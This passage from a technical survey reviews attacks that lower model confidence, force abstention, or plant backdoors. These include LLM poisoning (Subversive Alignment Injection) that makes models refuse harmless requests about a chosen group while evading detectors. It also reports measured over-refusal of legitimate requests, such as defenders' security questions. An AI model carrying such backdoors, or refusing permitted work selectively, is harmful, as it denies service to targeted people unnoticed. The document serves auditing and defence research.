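An attacker who wants to deny service needs only the half of ACE that lowers confidence. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested this "underconfidence attack" in *Calibration Attacks*, along with three others that raise confidence, randomise it, or combine both directions as ACE does. In the version that needs no inside knowledge of the model, the attacker submits slightly altered copies of an image and keeps each change that narrows the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes without changing the prediction.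 A fully successful attack brings the two classes almost to a tie, so confidence falls to about 0.50 or less, however many classes there are, which is below most thresholds.

The experiments used three sets of images (CIFAR-100, the Caltech-101 object photographs, and German traffic signs) and two types of image network, the older ResNet and the newer ViT. The attack did not change the predicted classes, so accuracy stayed the same.

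| Images and network | Accuracy | Mean confidence, before → after | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 88.1% | 0.916 → 0.465 | 5.2% → 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 93.5% | 0.882 → 0.404 | 6.4% → 57.2% |
| Caltech-101, ResNet | 96.6% | 0.936 → 0.605 | 3.5% → 36.1% |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 96.1% | 0.825 → 0.536 | 13.7% → 42.6% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 97.2% | 0.980 → 0.591 | 1.9% → 39.6% |
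| Traffic signs, ViT | 94.7% | 0.922 → 0.498 | 4.0% → 45.9% |

These are averages, and the experiments did not include a reject option. But the first model in the table has a mean confidence of 0.465, which would be higher if more than two thirds of the images still had a confidence of 0.70 or above. With τ at 0.70, the model would therefore withhold at least a third of its answers, and probably far more.

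Obadinma and colleagues found that lowering a classifier's confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images on which ResNet was about 90% confident, lowering the confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by ten took 36.5. Part of that difference is a ceiling effect, since confidence that starts at 90% has almost no room to rise. Starting from 80%, the averages were 6.5 and 9.8. The difference was larger with ViT, which took 8.8 queries to lower and 55.8 to raise.

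Whether the operator would notice the underconfidence attack depends on the detector and the dataset. Obadinma and colleagues tested three standard detectors of tampered images, measuring how often each rated an altered image as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-100, the detectors scored between 90% and 100% against ordinary attacks, but 54%, 71% and 90% against the underconfidence attack. On traffic signs, all three still scored around 90% or higher when the attacker had full access to the model.

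Like Mirage, the attack leaves accuracy far above confidence, but only on the altered inputs. The model itself is sound, so an auditor who tested it on clean reference data would get the results in the "before" column. The lender would have to check calibration on its live traffic, using the real outcomes of cases that human reviewers had handled.

Obadinma and colleagues also propose a defence called compression scaling. They assume that a good classifier is usually right, so they map low confidence scores into a higher, narrower range. This reduces the calibration error, but it seems of little use for a reject option because it leaves the order of cases by confidence mostly unchanged.

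Some systems use "learning to defer", in which an allocation rule sends each case either to the model or to one of several experts, whichever is predicted to do best. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked this rule rather than the experts. In the untargeted attack, the attacker alters an input so that the case goes to anyone but the best choice. In the targeted attack, the case goes to an expert the attacker has picked. Montreuil and colleagues suggest that if experts earn a fee per case, an attacker might steer work to a partner for financial gain.

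On CIFAR-100, the whole system was right 72.8% of the time without an attack and 17.2% of the time under the untargeted attack. A targeted attack in this research steers cases to a chosen expert. Accuracy fell to 13.4% when that expert was deliberately weak, and to 54.4% or 45.4% with two better experts. An operator would surely notice answers that bad and a sudden rise in one expert's workload. The experiments did not single out any group, but an attacker could alter only one group's applications and send them all to the slowest reviewer, which would come close to the lender's convoluted review.

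The same work includes a defence, SARD, which trains the allocation rule to withstand small changes to the input. It kept accuracy at 49.8% under the untargeted attack and at 62% or more under the targeted ones, but lowered accuracy in normal use from 72.8% to 67.0%. On a test of object detection, the loss in normal use was much smaller, half a point on a score of 44.4.

In the newest test, from industrial maintenance, *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that read a machine's sensors, estimate its remaining life and order repairs. The monitor compares each estimate with the machine's recent history. True remaining life cannot go up, and it can fall by at most one operating cycle per cycle. If an estimate breaks this rule by more than a set tolerance, the monitor abstains and calls a human planner. An attacker can therefore cause an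 abstention by making the estimate implausible, without touching any confidence score.

On data from simulated jet engines, the monitor abstained on 2.7% of clean readings. When Arunkumar and colleagues altered the sensor readings to trigger abstention, it abstained on 96.1% of queries. They did not defend against this attack, which they argue is "loud" because no wrong decision goes out and the operator soon learns that something is wrong. They suggest treating an unusual abstention rate across the fleet as a warning sign, but they have not tested such an alarm.

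The attack is easy to notice because it hits every machine. If the attacker jammed only one machine in fifty, the fleet's abstention rate would rise from 2.7% to about 4.6%, still within the operator's 5% target. The operator could still find the jammed machine by checking each machine separately, because each produces a long series of readings and a 96% abstention rate would stand out. But a loan applicant usually applies only once, so abstention rates can be measured only for groups, and someone has to think of the group first.

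All four of these attacks require the attacker to alter each person's input, which is hard to do for a whole group. Few applicants would sabotage their own applications, but a broker, a comparison website or a clinic that uploads scans might be able to alter the inputs of everyone it handles, and could choose whom to harm. Changes are easier to hide in images than in loan forms, where an applicant can point out that the stated income is false.

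### Attacks through training data or supplied weights

An attacker who gains access to the model before the operator deploys it can leave a lasting weakness, usually a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input. The model behaves normally without that pattern, so ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) uses a backdoor to attack a reject option that does not depend on confidence. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input could alter the predicted class. The system releases the prediction if the certifier finds a proof, and otherwise abstains and uses the fallback. With the backdoor in place, the certifier finds far fewer proofs for marked inputs, though the proofs it does find remain valid.

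The experiments covered two kinds of attacker. The first trains the model and sells it. On handwritten digits, the most damaging version cut the share of certified predictions on marked images by 95 percentage points, to zero, while the model still classified 98.6% of those images correctly. The second attacker only adds examples with the mark and random labels to the victim's training data, so the network never learns a stable answer for marked inputs. When these examples made up 1% of the training data, the certified share fell by 77 points in one series of tests and by 85 in another. The paper's abstract links the 95-point figure to 1% poisoned data, but in the detailed results that figure comes from the attacker who trains the model.

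The difference matters for covert denial because, when the attacker only added data, accuracy on marked digits fell from about 98% to about 30% or less, so most of the answers the system withheld were wrong. The pattern was the same for traffic signs, where the certified share fell by up to 46 points and accuracy was near 30%. In one setting, the mark led to certified mistakes instead of the intended abstentions. Models that the victim had trained specifically to be provable still certified about 94% of marked digits at the strictest level, although models trained this way classified only about 9% of marked digits correctly on average.

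Lorenz and colleagues give more thought than most to the fallback. If the model abstains on a share $a$ of cases, the average cost of a case is

$$
c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.
$$

They estimate that a human takes roughly a thousand times as long as the model to classify an image. In the 85-point test, the abstention rate on marked images rose from 11.7% to 96.5%. Counting one model prediction as one unit of work, the average work per marked image would rise from about 118 units to about 966. In one of their examples, an app store checks uploads for malware and reviews doubtful ones by hand. An attacker who hides the mark in a widely used piece of code could flood the reviewers and delay everyone's updates.

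This kind of overload can hurt people whose inputs carry no mark. Any input on which the model is genuinely uncertain joins the same queue, and the earlier evidence on uneven abstention shows that this happens more often to some groups than to others. An attacker who cannot target a group could still lengthen the wait mainly for groups with little data, and the delay would look like a result of understaffing.

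Defences designed for ordinary backdoors worked poorly against this one. Two detectors found nothing because they look for a mark that pushes the model towards one particular wrong class, and this backdoor has no target class. Removing inactive parts of the network raised the share of marked digits that were certified from 16% to 38%, compared with 91% of clean digits. Lorenz and colleagues advise operators to build a fallback that can handle the full load, and would like guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain.

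In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) used backdoors to manipulate the confidence of language models. They measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions, which differs from asking a chatbot how sure it is or observing whether it refuses to answer. The attacker fine-tunes the model with a two-part loss. One part pulls the options' probabilities towards equality on questions that contain a trigger, and the other trains the model to keep its original answers. Rabanser and colleagues later used the same kind of loss in Mirage, but targeted a group of people instead of questions with a trigger.

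The reported success rates are 100% on three models and 97.2% on the fourth, with the top answer unchanged. Each is the lower of two rates. One is the share of questions on which the mark makes the probabilities more even by any amount. The other is the share on which the attack enlarges the set of options that the model treats as plausible. Neither compares confidence with a threshold, so the success rates don't measure how many answers a reject option would have withheld.

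On medical exam questions, which were not part of the extra training, the success rate fell to 57.2% for Mistral-7B but stayed high for the other three models. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind those in use now, so the results show that the method can work, but not how vulnerable a current system is.

Zeng and colleagues also tried three defences on Mistral-7B. Further training on clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%. Deleting odd-looking words from the question cut it to 98%, and removing a fifth of the network's smallest weights cut it to 76.8%.

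The next attack concerns conformal prediction, which indicates doubt by giving several answers. For each case, it produces a set of classes guaranteed to contain the true class with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. It includes every class that scores at or above a cutoff, which the operator sets using the true class's scores on held-out cases with known outcomes. If the set contains "on time", "late" and "default", the lender learns nothing from it, so a system that acts only on small sets would in effect abstain.

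Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, cite earlier work by Li and colleagues in warning that someone who tampers with the training data or the held-out data can make the prediction sets far too large, or empty. For example, with 99 held-out loans and a 90% guarantee, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest score. Suppose ten of those loans have false outcomes recorded, so that the class recorded as true scores only 0.02 or less. The cutoff then falls to 0.02 at most, and nearly every class gets into every set. The guarantee still holds, because a set that lists every class always includes the true one. An operator who checked only the guarantee would therefore miss the problem, even though it would be obvious from the size of the sets.

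With a single cutoff, false records enlarge everybody's sets. Some operators compute a separate cutoff for each category of case, so that the guarantee also holds within each one. Arunkumar and colleagues do this for machines that run under different conditions. If a lender did this for groups of people to treat them fairly, an attacker could enlarge only one group's sets by adding false records about that group.

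Scholten and Günnemann propose a remedy that limits the influence of any single record. They divide the held-out data into separate parts, calculate a cutoff and a set of classes from each, and keep only the classes that appear in enough of the sets. They also train separate classifiers on separate parts of the training data and combine their predictions by vote. One false record affects only one part, so an attacker has to corrupt many parts to change the result. They can therefore prove, for an individual case, that an attacker who alters fewer than a certain number of records cannot add a class to the final set.

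Subpopulation poisoning, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the only attack here designed from the start to harm a group. The attacker corrupts training records that belong to, or resemble, the chosen group, while trying to leave everyone else's results unchanged. The attack requires no action by the group's members and no mark on their inputs. In the researchers' tests, some groups lost more accuracy than others.

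*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) explains why poisoning training data can harm mainly one group. Suppose a model treats a group separately from everyone else and predicts the most common label among that group's training examples. If an attacker flips more than half of those labels, the model gets the whole group wrong and nobody else. Real models share information between groups, so the effect is weaker. Larger models have more capacity to memorise the peculiarities of small groups, which should make them easier to attack. In 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, larger models were more vulnerable.

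It remains hard to predict which groups are at risk. Gupta and colleagues cite 2023 work with simple linear models on the Adult data that found no link between a group's size and its vulnerability. Groups formed by clustering similar records are easier to poison than groups a person would name, such as people of one race and occupation. This is somewhat reassuring, because a real attacker would more likely care about the second kind.

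An operator who tracked accuracy by group would see the damage. If it tracked only overall accuracy, it might not.

### What an outsider would have to combine

The owner's attack targets people because of who they are, without altering their applications or changing their predicted class. Subpopulation poisoning also leaves the applications unaltered, but it causes wrong predictions. The underconfidence attack lowers confidence without changing the predicted class, but the attacker must be able to alter the input. The confidence backdoor also requires adding something to the input.

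To reproduce the owner's attack, an outsider would have to combine the targeting used in subpopulation poisoning with the training method of the confidence backdoor. A supplier of finished models could do this most directly, because whoever trains the model can use Mirage and needs only examples of the group, which may come from public data. The supplier would not control the threshold, but could try to make the model's confidence on the group low enough to fall below any likely threshold. As with Mirage, recalibration would not undo the damage.

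Further training by the lender might remove the supplier's backdoor. It failed to do so in the language-model tests, but the clean questions used there never contained the mark that triggers the backdoor, so nothing in them contradicted the hidden behaviour. By contrast, members of a real group do appear in a lender's records. Training on those records would reward confident, correct answers about the people the supplier had targeted, and would plausibly gradually remove the backdoor. Very small groups, and groups the lender had never served, would get less of this protection.

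An attacker who can only add or alter data has a harder task. In the simple theory above, flipping 40% of a group's labels leaves the correct label in the majority, so a model whose confidence matched the label shares would still predict correctly, with a confidence of 0.60. Within some range, poisoning therefore lowers confidence without changing the prediction. Real networks do not match the label shares so closely, and some members of the group would get wrong predictions because most of the records like theirs had false labels. Gupta and colleagues measure accuracy, not confidence, so their experiments do not show how wide that range is in practice.

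Even a technically perfect outside attack would lack part of what makes the lender's scheme work, because the supplier doesn't run the review. If the lender acts in good faith, its analysts may approve the creditworthy applicants within a day or two, so the harm is a short delay. The outsider also doesn't learn which of the withheld applicants were good risks, although a rival lender might gain just from those applicants going elsewhere. The lender can also check the classifier's accuracy on withheld cases at any time, using records it has no motive to falsify.

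The table compares the attacks, with Mirage in the last row. "Accuracy kept" refers to the affected cases.

| Attack | What the attacker touches | What falls | Can it target a group? | Accuracy kept? | Would the operator notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (Galil and El-Yaniv) | Inputs | Confidence in right answers; confidence in wrong ones rises | Only by altering members' inputs | Yes overall, but the released answers get much worse | Probably, once outcomes arrive |
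| Underconfidence attack (Obadinma and colleagues) | Inputs | Confidence | Only by altering members' inputs | Yes | From lower coverage if many cases are hit; hard to see if few are |
| Attack on deferral (Montreuil and colleagues) | Inputs | Quality of the expert who gets the case | Only by altering members' inputs | No | Yes, from errors and workloads |
| Forced abstention (Arunkumar and colleagues) | Sensor readings | Plausibility of the estimate | One machine at a time, in principle | No wrong decision goes out | Yes across a fleet; for one machine, from its own record |
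| Certifier backdoor (Lorenz and colleagues) | Training data or weights | Share of predictions with a proof | Only inputs with the mark | Yes if the attacker trains the model; no with poisoned data alone | Not in tests on clean data; later, from the load on the fallback |
| Confidence backdoor (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights | Probability of the top option | Only inputs with the mark | Yes | Not in tests on clean questions |
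| Conformal poisoning (Scholten and Günnemann) | Training or held-out data | Cutoff, so the sets grow | If the group has its own cutoff | Enlarged sets still contain the truth | Yes, from the size of the sets |
| Subpopulation poisoning (Gupta and colleagues) | Training data | Accuracy | Yes | No | Only from accuracy by group |
| Mirage | The whole training process | Confidence | Yes | Yes | The operator is the attacker |

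## Refusals in language models aimed at particular groups

A chatbot can decline to serve someone by writing a refusal, usually an apology and a statement that it cannot help. A selective classifier abstains when its confidence score falls below the threshold τ, whereas a language model refuses because its developers trained it on examples of requests followed by refusals, and it learned to refuse similar requests.

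An auditor therefore has no single score to compare with a threshold. Researchers have looked for a similar measure inside the models. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) cites a study that switched refusal on and off in many chat models by changing their internal activity along one direction. It also cites a later study that found several dimensions, which varied with the model's architecture.

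Refusals can be hard to identify even from the text of a response. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, counted 1,743 responses in which Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, failed to do what the user asked. Only 38 were outright refusals. In the rest, the model evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

A refusal also leaves less evidence than an abstention, because a classifier that abstains still has an unreleased prediction that an evaluator can compare with the outcome. A language model that refuses has written no answer, so the evaluator's nearest substitute is the answer the model gives to the same question when the user names another group.

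A chatbot's operator can use safety as a respectable excuse for refusing a chosen group, just as the lender in the earlier scenario uses doubt. Models with genuine safety training also refuse people who have good reasons for asking, which makes the excuse more believable. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 43.8% of requests from network defenders for help in making systems harder to attack, and that they refused more often when the defenders explained that they had authorisation.

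### Subversive Alignment Injection

Developers often adapt an open model to a particular job by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and many download adapters from public sites. Al Mamun and colleagues introduced Subversive Alignment Injection, in which an attacker trains an adapter that makes a model refuse harmless requests about a chosen group, then publishes it. Most of the training examples are ordinary requests with useful answers. The attacker adds some that pair requests about the target group with a refusal, and others that pair the same requests about different groups with a proper answer. The model learns from this contrast to refuse because of the group, whatever the subject of the request.

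The first tests used four models from 2023 and four targets: men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. With 12% of the training data devoted to the attack, the models refused on average 88% to 91% of harmless requests about the targets and about 2% of requests on other topics. They scored about as well as untampered models on a standard test of helpfulness and still refused harmful requests. With 2% poisoned data, one of the models refused 68% of harmless requests about the targets. A narrower attack, aimed only at the Democratic Party's health policy, needed only 0.2% poisoned data to reach a refusal rate of 73%.

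Refusing to discuss lawyers is censorship, but it does not deny service to lawyers who ask about something else. Three further tests come closer to that. Al Mamun and colleagues report them as a demographic-parity difference, another name for statistical parity: the gap between groups in the rate of favourable outcomes. If an answer counts as the favourable outcome,

$$
\Delta_{DP}=\Pr(\text{answer}\mid\text{other groups})-\Pr(\text{answer}\mid\text{target group}).
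$$

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot the same 50 medical questions twice, changing only the patient's stated ethnicity. The chatbot answers 48 in one version and 36 in the other, so its answer rates are 96% and 72%, a difference of 24 percentage points.

The table gives the results with 1% poisoned data.

| Application | Target group | Refused or rejected, target group | Refused or rejected, others | Difference |
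|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbot | Patients who give their ethnicity as South Asian | 23% | Close to 0% | 23 points |
| Nine other chat tasks, such as education and careers | Users of one ethnicity | Up to 40% | About 2% | Up to 38 points |
| Résumé screening | Stanford graduates | 27% | 2% | 25 points |

The paper gives the résumé difference as about 27 points, but the two rates differ by 25. The 38-point figure for the chat tasks is the highest result, not an average. The medical and résumé tests used 100 prompts for each group, so the true differences could easily be eight or nine points higher or lower, but the measured differences are still far too large to be due to chance.

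The résumé test shows how a refusal can go unnoticed. One step of the system summarises each résumé, and the next judges the candidate from the summary. When the model refuses to summarise a résumé, the second step has no qualifications to judge and the candidate scores badly. A recruiter who reads only the final decisions will think the applicant is weak. This is worse for the applicant than the lender's "uncertain" label, which at least leads to a review.

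At this level of poisoning, most members of the target group still got an answer. More poisoned data raised the refusal rates in all three applications. The attacker here is a supplier, but an operator could train its own model in the same way.

### Why the defences missed it

Al Mamun and colleagues tested several kinds of defence. One, which checks an adapter's weights for signs of tampering, classified all ten poisoned adapters as harmless, although its training data included adapters that refused other topics. Another, which looks for unusual activity inside the model while it reads a prompt, caught nearly all prompts that triggered older attacks, but its reported accuracy on this attack was between 5% and 13%. Those figures are probably the share of poisoned prompts it caught, since a detector that labelled every prompt normal would have scored 50% on a balanced test.

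The second detector was trained on a model that refused requests about men, then tested on one that refused requests about the Democratic Party. This is a fair test of a defender who does not know the target group, but it does not show that a defender who guessed the group correctly would fail.

A third defence discards the training examples that the model finds hardest to learn, on the theory that poisoned examples are harder to learn than clean ones. Discarding half of the data removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would have. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the refusals were easy to learn because the model could already refuse.

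They support this with a calculation that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance between distributions as in Mirage. If the original model refuses a request with probability $p$, the smallest change that raises this to $\alpha$ has size

$$
D(\alpha\,\|\,p)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.
$$

For $\alpha=0.9$, the result is 3.8 if the model already refuses one such request in a hundred, and 12.1 for a behaviour it would show once in a million. The argument depends on the model already being more likely to refuse than to show the other behaviour. The paper also claims the advantage whenever the new behaviour requires reshaping the answers, but this does not follow if that behaviour was already common.

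The attack also worked in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model and send in only their updates. When two of the ten participants were malicious, the model refused 95% to 98% of requests about the target. Four defences designed to limit or reject suspicious updates left the rate at 91% to 97%.

Further training on clean data helped more. After long training on 1,000 examples about cricket, the refusal rate fell to between 19% and 27%, depending on the target. Clean examples about the target group might lower it further, but a developer would have to know which group was targeted.

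### Blocking users through false alarms

Earlier attacks made safety systems refuse harmless requests but did not target particular groups. Many services use a safety filter, a separate model that checks each request and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) showed that an attacker could make such a filter block harmless requests by tampering with the software on a user's computer so that it adds a short, harmless-looking text to every request. About 30 characters were enough to make Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter block over 97% of requests. In another version, an attacker with access to the training process used 20 poisoned examples to make a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of requests.

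The false-alarm attack reaches people through their software, so an attacker could in principle target a group by altering its members' software. The victims would also look guilty, because the filter would repeatedly log their requests as dangerous. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes a later attack that instead makes the filter reason at great length. It slowed responses by up to 148 times and could delay everyone who shared the filter.

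### How much poison an attacker needs

Al Mamun and colleagues measure poison as a share of the training data. One per cent of the data used to train a large model from scratch would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share is the wrong measure. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

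At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, the number of poisoned examples was again the most important factor, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

This makes poisoning more practical against large models, but the figure of 250 does not estimate how many poisoned documents a targeted refusal would need. A fixed trigger is simpler to learn than the many ways and contexts in which people mention a group. The health-policy target needed less poison, which is consistent with this explanation. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release.

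### Removing a refusal backdoor

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, compared clean and backdoored models to find internal features common to several kinds of backdoor. They found five such features in Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model. They then trained models on poisoned data while suppressing the shared features. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate from 95% to 3% for a backdoor that elicited harmful answers, and from 100% to zero for one that produced a fixed threatening message.

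Backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests were harder to suppress. Mahmoud and colleagues think this is probably because these backdoors share mechanisms with legitimate refusals, which agrees with Al Mamun and colleagues' explanation of why refusals are easy to implant. But the evidence is mixed. In a finished Qwen3-8B model, suppressing just one of the five features removed the refusal backdoor completely, while suppressing each of three others reduced it by 30% to 68% and suppressing the fifth had no effect.

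A defence that removes unwanted refusals might also remove wanted ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their training method left general knowledge almost unchanged, but a knowledge test does not measure whether a model will still refuse to help poison someone.

Refusals tied to a group may be even harder to find with this method. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model favour Israel in its answers. The shared features had no reliable effect on this backdoor, and the features that did affect it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. Subversive Alignment Injection similarly ties a behaviour to a subject and needs no separate trigger, so a defender might have to search for features specific to each group.

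### Testing with matched prompts

The most direct test is to send a model pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) combined 800 templates with 41 groups to build 32,800 prompts asking for demeaning text about each group. Models refused more often when the target was transgender people, Jews or Muslims than when it was men or Taoists. These refusals protect the targeted group, but they would look like discrimination against it under a demographic-parity difference that counts every answer as favourable. A test for denial of service therefore has to use harmless requests that a member of the group might really make.

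The auditor also has to decide how to indicate the user's identity to the model. Haq and Saldías asked Gemma 3 12B to complete 2,219 beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia. By their estimate, it failed to do so 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white. The gap almost disappeared when the instruction was in African American English and did not state the user's race. Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety training that reacts to explicit words. But when the model responds to half a sentence by requesting "the full prompt", the cause may be confusion about the task rather than refusal, and it remains unclear why one group's prompts caused that confusion more often.

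Testing a model on one task or with one wording is not enough to establish whether it refuses some groups more than others. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 models to answer as 15 different personas, using three tasks and nine wordings. Refusals depended more on the model and task than on the persona. Average refusal rates were 1% for a logic task and 15% for judging whether a text was offensive.

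How many prompts an auditor needs depends on the size of the difference and on how often the model refuses anyway. If the refusal rates for two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number of prompts per group is

$$
n\approx 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.
$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Difference in refusal rate | Prompts per group if the model refuses others 2% of the time | Prompts per group if it refuses others 40% of the time |
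|---|---|---|
| 23 points | about 30 | about 70 |
| 10 points | about 100 | about 380 |
| 5 points | about 270 | about 1,500 |
| 2 points | about 1,100 | about 9,500 |

The formula treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated. Matching them in pairs can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, because the auditor can ignore every pair that the model treats alike. Suppose a model refuses 38% of prompts in both versions, 7% only for the target group and 2% only for the other group. Detecting this 5-point difference takes about 280 pairs, compared with 1,500 prompts per group without matching. Testing 40 groups roughly doubles the number of pairs, because it requires a stricter significance level.

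An attacker can make the test much harder by limiting the refusals to one context. If a model refuses 73% of the target group's questions about health policy and 2% of everything else, and one test prompt in fifty concerns health policy, the overall difference is only 1.4 points. The auditor would need about 2,000 unmatched prompts per group to detect this difference, but a few dozen would be enough if they were all about health policy.

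### When a gap points to an attack

Some models show gaps in refusal rates as large as those in the poisoning experiments, even though nobody is known to have attacked them. In *VISTA* (2026), which tested models that describe photographs, Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused to fill in a survey touching on abortion for 61% of invented people who had not finished high school, against 4% of those with some college education. This 57-point gap is larger than any in the table of poisoned applications, but the invented people also differed in other ways, so education may not explain the whole gap.

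A large gap is therefore good evidence of unequal service but weak evidence that someone intended it. Under the five-condition definition of covert denial, an auditor would still have to show that someone caused the refusals and chose the group.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows how hard it is to tell deliberate targeting from accident in a released product. The security company CrowdStrike tested the model on programming tasks that mentioned politically sensitive names, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The test comprised 30,250 runs, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. When a task mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, the model refused to write code 45% of the time, according to heise online's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code with Politically Sensitive Terms*. The researchers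 suspected a built-in "kill switch", because the model would prepare a detailed answer and then break off. But they suggested an accidental cause for the insecure code it wrote in other cases. Lawfare quotes their view that training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate such names with bad things in general.

If a model uses an adapter, an auditor can narrow down the cause of a gap by running the same matched prompts on the original model without the adapter. If the gap appears only with the adapter, the adapter's training produced it. The auditor could then check whether someone had added refusals of harmless requests about that group to the training data. Al Mamun and colleagues recommend checking refusal examples by hand, since a few hundred are usually enough for safety training, but they consider this impractical for large collections.

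## Telling induced doubt from real doubt by checking calibration

Mirage leaves a gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the attacked model's confidence in its answers about willows was around 0.19, but 92% of those answers were right. If the doubt had been real, only about 19% of them would have been right.

Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor look for this gap in each confidence bin, using a reference set of labelled cases. The check uses much the same evidence as measuring accuracy on withheld cases, but the auditor doesn't have to guess the target group in advance. Mirage pushes the targeted cases towards a single confidence level, so they collect in one bin or a few neighbouring ones.

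The reference set has to include cases where the model abstains. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, measure calibration only on the cases a classifier accepts, because they want the probabilities users see to be trustworthy. A lender could report that figure honestly and still hide an attack, because if its model abstained on the whole target group, the calculation would include no one from that group.

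### The gap in five experiments

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after the attack, and the gap between accuracy and confidence in the bin that Mirage targeted. The "expected gap" is the group's accuracy minus the target confidence, which is the gap the auditor would find if the bin held only targeted cases.

| Dataset | ECE, before → after | Aimed-at confidence | Accuracy in the group | Expected gap | Measured gap in the bin |
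|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.033 → 0.091 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Credit | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Adult | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The ECE roughly doubled or tripled on every dataset, and the gap in the targeted bin was larger still. But the measured gap was always smaller than the expected one, because other cases fall into the same bin and dilute it. If targeted cases make up a share $w$ of the bin and have a gap of $G$, and the other cases have a gap of $H$, then

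$$
\text{measured gap}=\big|\,wG+(1-w)H\,\big|.
$$

If the other cases are well calibrated, so that $H=0$, a measured gap of 0.58 and an expected gap of 0.73 on CIFAR-100 imply that willows make up about 80% of the bin, or roughly 100 willows and 25 other pictures. On Credit, the same calculation gives 34%, so the 194 targeted borrowers share their bin with about 380 others. These counts are rough because some targeted cases fall in neighbouring bins.

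Dilution is worse with two classes, so the check is weakest for yes-or-no decisions such as lending. Real doubt seldom lowers a model's confidence to 0.19 when it chooses among 20 categories, so the willows are almost the only cases that low. But a model that chooses between "repays" and "defaults" never has a confidence below 0.50, and many ordinary borderline borrowers get about 0.60.

An owner could also make $H$ negative on purpose. If the Credit model gave a confidence of 0.60 to about 650 other borrowers and was right about only half of them, its overconfidence on them would cancel its underconfidence on the targeted borrowers, and the bin would look perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues did not test this.

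The ECE dilutes the gap further because it averages over all bins. A group can raise it by little more than the group's share of the data times its gap. For willows that is 1% of 0.73, or about 0.007, but the reported ECE rose by 0.116. On Credit the rise was almost three times what the targeted borrowers could account for. The paper does not explain the excess. The additional training alone is an unlikely cause, because the same training with ε at 0.8 left the CIFAR-100 model's ECE at 0.068, up from 0.066. If an attack changed only the willows' scores, the ECE would rise to about 0.073, and nobody would notice. An auditor should therefore rely on the bins more than on the total.

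### Why a weaker attack is harder to find

The calibration gap narrows as the owner raises ε, the lead that Mirage gives the true class. The table shows the measured gap in the targeted bin.

| Dataset | ε = 0 | ε as in the main experiments (0.10 to 0.20) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| UTKFace | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
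| Credit | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Adult | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

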